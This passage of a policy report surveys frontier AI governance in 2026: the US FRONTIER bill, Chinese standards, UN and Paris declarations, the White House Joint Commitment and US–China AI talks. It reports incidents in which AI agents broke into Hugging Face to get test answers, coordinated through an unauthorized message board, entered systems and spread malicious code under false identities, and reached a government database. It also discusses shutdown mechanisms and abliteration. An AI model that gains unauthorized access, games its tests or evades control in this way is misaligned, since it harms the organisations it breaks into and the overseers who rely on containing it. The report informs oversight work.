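In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make much of this compulsory. The bill would put the Commerce Department in charge because, Trahan said, AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency" rather than in the national security apparatus.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from California's SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same definition of a catastrophe, and it would likewise require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The risks it covers include help with CBRN or cyber weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control.

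The duties increase with a company's size:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with at least $1 billion of spending on AI and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would also publish a framework and pay for an independent audit each year.
- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, would also hire a verification organisation licensed by the government.

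The annual auditor would check whether a company follows its framework, while the verification organisation would have the harder job of checking whether the framework is good enough. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. This would solve one problem with METR's reviews of Anthropic, which METR could at first publish only with the company's permission. The licence would also require independence from the AI industry, which might be difficult for an organisation whose staff have close friends at the companies they review. In return, verification organisations would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they had done careless work.

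The bill defines how much risk is acceptable, a question that governments left open in Seoul. A model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. The definition sets no fixed limit on risk. For example, if a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion, so a company that expected $20 billion in benefits could argue that the model passes. The definition would not support an objection that no company should take such a chance.

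The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's release, further development or use inside the company after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and that no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. The Seoul commitments gave no outsider the power to stop a company.

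Incident reports would go to the government confidentially. The public would get only anonymized totals, in annual reports to Congress starting by January 2028. The bill also lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without defining it, so it is unclear what would count. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, might argue that the company never lost control of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

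The other dispute is over state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered a review of them and set up a task force to challenge some in court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft from which the FRONTIER bill developed would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The bill is narrower. Trahan's office says it would stop states from adding new substantive duties concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. State attorneys general could still ask to receive incident reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules.

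In early September the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### China's standards and planned law

China has had compulsory rules on generative AI since August 2023, before the Bletchley summit. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually assess its safety and register it with the internet regulator, whose local offices also test models. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks for these assessments. Most concern a model's output, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that threatens state power.

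Loss of control appears in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards published in September 2024. The committee explicitly linked the framework to an international text by describing it as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. It warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. This warning was clearer than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed. The committee also warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second version of the framework, published a year later, expanded on the weapons risk and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

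The framework is guidance, so companies can legally ignore it. It matters because the same committee writes national standards, and a warning in the framework could become a test that companies have to pass. When the 2025 standard came out, there was no such test for loss of control.

Chinese laboratories have gone further than their regulators. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" that give early warning, much like the thresholds in commitment II. The laboratory then tested a range of models for deception, the ability to copy themselves, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that none had crossed a red line. Although it never signed the Seoul commitments, the laboratory did more to carry them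 out than Zhipu, a signatory.

Law is moving more slowly. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but leaves the details to others. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the "whole life cycle" of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That phrase could include training and use inside a company, which the rules on public chatbots do not cover, but it does not settle whether developers will have to test for loss of control.

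### What a common standard would have to reconcile

The American FRONTIER bill and the Chinese framework both cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The two governments' actual tests overlap much less. The American order is about hacking, while China's compulsory tests are mostly about content. A common standard could leave out political content, which Washington would not agree to test for, but Beijing would then have to add tests that it does not yet require.

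The two governments also have different powers over testing. In China, a company must register before it offers a chatbot to the public, so officials can delay a release. American officials need the developer's invitation to test a model, unless they use export controls, and the companies do most of the testing themselves. If both governments agreed on a test, China could require its companies to take it, but the United States would need a new law or voluntary cooperation from its companies. The difference is smaller for models that companies use only internally, because neither national government now requires tests of those.

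Publication may be the hardest part. China publishes its standards and a list of registered services, but not each model's results. In the United States, California requires companies to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments, while the federal government keeps its test and its threshold secret. American officials are not going to show Beijing the NSA's cyber tests, so any exchange of testing practice would have to start elsewhere. Tests for deception and self-copying look more promising, since the Shanghai laboratory and several American companies already run them and publish some of their results.

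## The declarations of September to December 2026

Governments and companies signed four new texts on frontier AI in the last months of 2026. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations on 21 September. The following week, six American companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. In early December, several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The American government signed only the Joint Commitment, and China's government signed none of the four texts.

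### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in New York as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The text, which is less than a page long, warns of "serious risks to safety and security" and says AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". It does not name any kind of weapon or mention extinction.

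They make demands of three groups. Companies should develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

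"Mandatory" is a stronger word than governments used at Bletchley or Seoul, but it is unclear who would require the tests. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release, and a company can make a test mandatory only under its own rules. If the leaders wanted a legal requirement, they would more naturally have put it in their demand to governments, which does not include one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported the Call as a demand for mandatory testing before release and did not discuss who would require it.

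The signatories promise nothing themselves. They say that industry, governments and society "must act now", but they set no date. They refer to capability thresholds without saying what these are or who would choose them. The leaders ask UN members only to explore creating a body that might check compliance.

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). One of them, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, and the text remains open to others. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. South Africa and Türkiye are not on the list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, so the Call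 had signatories beyond the usual summit governments.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Most leading developers are therefore based outside the signatory countries, although Canada has Cohere and the United Arab Emirates has G42. The signatories still have some power over developers based elsewhere. The European Commission, for example, can already fine American companies under the AI Act.

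It is unclear why the absent governments stayed out, or whether Stubb and Støre asked all of them to join. Two of them had plans of their own. France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the subject, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Opposition to an international institution cannot by itself explain China's absence, because Xi's 2023 initiative had called for discussions about one at the UN.

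The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call, as the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported.

### The incidents it cites

The leaders write that AI systems have recently bypassed test safeguards, exploited security flaws and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They do not name a company, but the description closely fits the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July.

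In an essay for Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, dates the break-in to 9–13 July and says the models were trying to get the answers to the exercise they had been set. The UN's scientific panel found that a group of OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

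Barrot also describes several incidents at Anthropic. Versions of its Claude model entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code by creating false identities. Anthropic had not meant them to have internet access. Barrot adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident.

A third case became public on 23 September, when the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the Call, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agent reached non-public information. The Center on International Cooperation identifies the target as a database of health statistics.

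None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They matter for the Call because they involve unreleased or internal uses of models as well as products on sale, and because outsiders depended on companies or victims to tell them what had happened. The Australian public learned of the June intrusion about three months later. Shared incident reports would help shorten that delay. Mandatory testing is a less complete answer, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

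There is also evidence of ordinary carelessness. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. These failures call for better management whether or not the models have goals of their own.

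### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the launch of the Call, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting because of the summer's incidents. It argued that AI safety fell within the Council's remit of international peace and security because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

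Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and three chief executives joined him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes their proposals.

Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control as threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security.

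Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities, and for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and experts to warn one another of new threats. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This standard is stricter than OpenAI's own policy, which makes allowance for what rivals release.

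Delangue, whose company was attacked in July, was the most sceptical of the four about how people talk about AI. He warned against science-fiction imagery and said the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He also told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards against misuse can therefore hinder defenders, a problem that none of the four autumn texts discusses directly.

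All four speakers wanted better reporting of incidents, but the governments disagreed more. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". He wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight.

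Russia agreed with Washington on one point. Its representative said that humans must control AI, but that each state should choose its own controls. He also wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to work by consensus, which would leave little room for company executives. Britain's foreign secretary said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and its developers transparent. Liberia's ambassador said the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence, but warned against regulating too much as well as too little.

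The meeting was a briefing, so the governments did not have to settle these differences in a common text. Barrot called it the first step in an international effort at regulation that will take time but is "irreversible". Kratsios's speech gives reason to doubt that the effort is irreversible, since the United States, which has the most leading developers, had just rejected international regulation. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), another Reuters report, described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails at all.

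According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

The UN returned to it twice in November. A Special Summit on AI Safety met in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call. She is not a neutral judge, and her ministry described the main message in much weaker terms than the Call, saying that AI should be human-centric and its benefits more evenly shared.

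On 24 November Guterres asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems", shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust because governments held the makers to account. He also urged nations to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). The Call had lacked a deadline, though the secretary-general cannot impose this one on anyone.

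### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House at the end of September. He then signed the Joint Commitment with Sundar Pichai of Google's parent, Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump called the technology "Super Intelligence", the name his administration now prefers for AI in general.

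According to the document, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* and Duball describe its four points:

1. Each company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
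2. An internal team, with enough authority to do the job, checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
3. Independent outsiders evaluate the company.
4. An independent committee at board level reviews reports on the controls.

The phrase about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The Hugging Face break-in shows how the four points should work together. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and believed its test environment was isolated. Under the second point, a separate team should have checked whether it was before the test began. An outside auditor could later ask for the team's records, and the board committee would learn of any disagreement between the team and the managers who wanted quick results.

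The Joint Commitment addresses a weakness, since most of the safety frameworks SaferAI graded had nothing on internal audit. It will have made a difference if xAI, whose framework names no decision-maker, creates a team and a committee with real authority.

The audits are the vaguest part. The companies must find their own evaluators, and Duball describes the assessment requirements as broad. A company could choose a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor sees and keep the result private. The licensed verification organisations proposed in the FRONTIER bill would prevent much of this.

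As Duball and Tom's Hardware describe them, the four points neither set a risk threshold nor require a company to withhold a model after a bad audit. All six companies had already joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, five of them in Seoul and Nvidia in February 2025, and so had promised to hold back a model whose risks stayed above their own thresholds. Compared with those commitments, the Joint Commitment places more demands on the companies' internal organisation and fewer on their decisions about releasing models.

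The original announcement included no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In Hollis's terms, a "morally binding" agreement is an ordinary political commitment. It shows the companies that the president expects them to keep their word, which may matter a great deal to firms that want government contracts and export licences, but it gives no one the right to sue them for breaking it.

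Trump said that if people used frontier models to do harm, "we are going to nab them", and mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. These agencies mostly pursue criminals and foreign enemies. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

In early December, the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed that the internal teams and partnerships with outside evaluators should be in place by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites Semafor's report that these dates are "binding", but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The order is slightly odd, because the outside evaluators are due a month before the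 controls they are to evaluate.

Supporters presented the Joint Commitment as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and not "the only thing we will ever do". Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also approved, with reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

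Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. He told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American people suffer the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. A month before the deadlines, it is too early to say whether he is right about this text, but the companies' record since Seoul supports his point about the race. Several developers weakened their promises to pause because they did not want to stop while competitors went on, and the Joint Commitment does not address that problem.

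AI companies may face some liability even without a new agreement. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the models acted autonomously. If they win, companies will have a financial reason to control their agents, even if they feel no moral obligation to do so. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

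It is unclear whether Congress will legislate as well. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) says the Joint Commitment leaves room for federal legislation, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes such legislation. Two months later Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, asked Congress to act at once and create a separate AI regulator. He wrote that he had "always wanted technological advances to go as fast as possible" but felt differently about AI.

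### The Paris Call

France published the next text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch version is titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) and lists everyone who signed on 9 November.

The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. They credit earlier work, including the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting at Evian, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. They do not mention Bletchley or the Joint Commitment.

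The first of the signatories' three commitments is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This wording is plainer than Bletchley's and closer to how researchers describe the problem.

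Under the same commitment, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results. This would make results easier to compare, which the network of AI institutes had found difficult in its first joint test. Outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists, but each signatory can decide what counts as sensitive.

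In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country, and the promise of compliance requires nothing where authorities have no such standards. A company that serves European customers must already satisfy the AI Act, while the US government's testing framework is voluntary and secret.

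Governments also "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This wording commits them to very little, but few earlier texts had raised the subject.

The third commitment covers sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warning. In the heading, the signatories "are committed" to all three, but in the text below it they "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call for Control had explicitly asked for shared reports, and three of the people who briefed the Security Council had asked for a system to handle them. In Paris, governments and companies that broadly supported the idea agreed only to consider whether they needed such a system.

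The firmest promise in this part is that governments "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for employees and others with reasonable grounds to warn of systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone can check whether a government has opened such a channel, but there is no deadline for opening one.

### Shutdowns and open weights

The promise most likely to affect developers directly is to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down any model operations "within their control", even while a company is training the model or using it only internally. Restricting or pausing operations also counts. Earlier commitments had mostly dealt with whether to release a model, but the Paris wording covers the period before release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

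For a shutdown mechanism to work, the company must notice that something is wrong, identify every running copy of the model, stop the copies and cut off the access they have gained to other systems. If an agent has stolen a password or started a program on someone else's computer, switching off the agent will not undo that. The July incident lasted from the 9th to the 13th, so a good shutdown mechanism would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had known early enough to use it.

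The developers do not say when they would use the mechanism or who would decide. Five of the nine companies had promised in Seoul to stop if a model's risks went above a threshold, but not to have a tested way of stopping a model that was already running. The two promises would complement each other, but the companies did not repeat the Seoul promise in Paris, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their own policies on it.

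The words "within their control" also exclude open-weight models that others have downloaded. Several of the companies in Paris publish such models or, like Hugging Face, host them. They "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They say it is important to address this "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development".

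This describes the problem fairly but does not answer it. The signatories could have promised to test an open model with its safeguards removed, since some users will certainly remove them, and to withhold the weights if the model then proved too dangerous, but they did not. Such a promise would have been hardest for the companies whose business depends on open models, and their presence probably explains the balanced wording.

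Other promises have broad exceptions. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with outside testers can meet this commitment by continuing to do so, while a company that doesn't may be able to argue that working without them is its existing practice.

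### Who was missing in Paris

The Paris Call is best compared with the testing statement from the second day at Bletchley, which governments and companies also adopted together. Only Canada, France, Japan and Britain, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, took part in both. The United States, Germany, Italy, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU supported the earlier text but did not sign the Paris Call.

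Five of the nine Paris governments had also signed the Call for Control: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Most of the leaders who had signed in September, including those of Germany and Spain, did not sign again. Their reasons are unclear, but some may have considered the Call or European law sufficient.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not sign the Paris text, although all four had signed Trump's Joint Commitment six weeks earlier. They may have objected to the Paris text's repeated references to oversight by public authorities, which the White House text leaves out. Meta had also refused to sign the EU's code of practice. But this explanation does not fit Google, which has usually joined international commitments of this kind and signed the Dumfries House Principles a few weeks later.

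No Chinese developer signed in Paris either, although Zhipu had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. A common evaluation framework would not directly apply to the Chinese open models that Hugging Face and many others use.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn, and about two months of negotiations followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The signing came a few days after Burnham said that AI was reaching a "tipping point" at which it could escape human control. The drafter was a private foundation and the signatories named in LaCasse's article are companies, although the article's headline credits the agreement to "the UK".

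Ten principles set out a "human-centred approach" to AI. Developers should make models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them. The principles also include prudence, fairness, respect for human dignity and protection of the environment. The main goals, that AI should serve people and not damage nature, reflect the King's own interests. In a speech at Buckingham Palace, he said that humanity, "as part of nature", should remain "sacred".

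| Company | Joint Commitment | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | No | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | No | Signed |
| Microsoft | No | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | No | Not named in reports |
| xAI | Signed | No | Not named in reports |
| Mistral | No | Signed | Not named in reports |

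This is the weakest of the four when judged by the six questions. LaCasse reports no threshold, deadline or inspector, and says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. "Honest" and "prudent" are hard to test, so a company accused of breaking such a principle can usually say it understood the word differently.

That vagueness may explain the wide support. Google and Nvidia signed the same text as Microsoft, while neither the Joint Commitment nor the Paris Call had been signed by all three. The King said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but also a "remarkable willingness to listen". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more definite on the occasion than the reported principles, saying developers should build AI as a tool for science and progress, not as "an unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity".

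### What is new since Bletchley and Seoul

In 2023, governments at Bletchley wrote that there was "potential" for serious harm. Three years later, leaders could point to AI systems that had already escaped tests and entered other organisations' computers. These incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, as the organiser of the Paris summit did in February 2025. They do not prove that a system could escape permanently or cause a catastrophe, and the September and November texts do not say that they do.

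The incidents also led people to ask for incident reporting, which was missing from the companies' earlier promises. It is now a central demand of the Call and part of one of the three Paris commitments. It may be the easiest subject to make progress on, because a country can report an incident without accepting anyone else's limit on its models. But governments will need to agree on what counts as an incident, and a company will always have reasons to describe a serious one as minor.

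The Call also goes beyond the summits by describing an international institution that could verify what is being done. The scientific report and further meetings that governments set up at Bletchley could not do this. The signatories would need the United States, whose representative told the Security Council two days after the Call that talks must not lead to global governance.

There has been little progress on thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, and companies had promised to set their own. The Call assumes that thresholds will exist, and the Paris signatories plan common evaluations without saying what result would be unacceptable. A developer could therefore take part in every evaluation, publish the findings in the right format and release the model whatever the results.

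The newer declarations also have fewer countries behind them. The Bletchley Declaration had 28, including the United States and China. The Call had 20 at its launch and the Paris Call had nine, and neither included the United States or China. Smaller groups can agree on stronger wording, as they did in Paris on shutdowns and whistleblowers. The Center on International Cooperation sees three levels of activity, which are these coalitions, the UN's processes for all countries, and a "narrow" US–China arrangement on AI incidents, reached when Trump met Xi in the same week as the Call.

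## The US–China talks under Trump and Xi, 2025 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments returned to the subject of AI risk in May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious events involving AI systems. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American side reported a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government appears to have explained how the incident channel will work. That autumn, the United States also tightened its chip controls, and China proposed its own controls on AI exports.

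### 2025: trade without AI talks

Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI than its predecessor. In 2025 the United States and China mostly negotiated about trade. That May, the White House identified Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the US negotiators and Vice Premier He Lifeng as China's. All three later handled the talks on AI.

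Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in South Korea in the autumn of 2025 in which both governments bargained over technology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed to effectively eliminate its current and proposed export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported that the United States postponed until 10 November 2026 a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies.

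### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The change came in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a powerful new model. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both governments, and that the two sides had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. One senior official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had with China in other fields.

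American media reported three planned topics for the summit, according to The Wire China: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, dated 17 May, announced that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Bessent was the first to tell the public that they had agreed to hold AI talks. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). He said the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*).

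However, the two sides signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) pointed out four months later in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The AI chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were not reaching buyers there either.

One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford-hosted discussion of the summit, thought that Chinese officials had become worried about AI agents. American companies might develop strong hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. This gave Beijing an incentive to seek agreements on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication. But the contributor thought that Beijing also saw agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it would probably pursue both rules and faster development.

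The talks took months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, given how fast the technology was advancing and how many incidents had occurred.

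### The American proposal in New York

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. Bessent told reporters it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

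Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. This mattered because disagreement over those controls was one reason the Geneva dialogue had failed. By keeping them out, the Americans avoided trading chips for safety promises, but they offered Beijing nothing on the subject it cared about most.

The Chinese account was much shorter. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It did not mention an alert system. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and had included AI. At that point, China had not publicly accepted or rejected the American proposal for an incident channel.

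### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump on the 24th. At the meeting, he said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". He also said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

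Both sides were suspicious of the idea of slowing down. Trump had called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China in the AI race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "fearmongering" to help the United States. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both accusations and adds that the rhetoric then cooled.

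The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on Friday 25 September. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages of both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
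| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that officials very probably worked from a common text. Each government has said on the record that it agreed to discuss risks and set up a channel. This makes the agreement easier to attribute to both governments than the one at Woodside in 2023, when only the United States stated a purpose for the talks in its readout.

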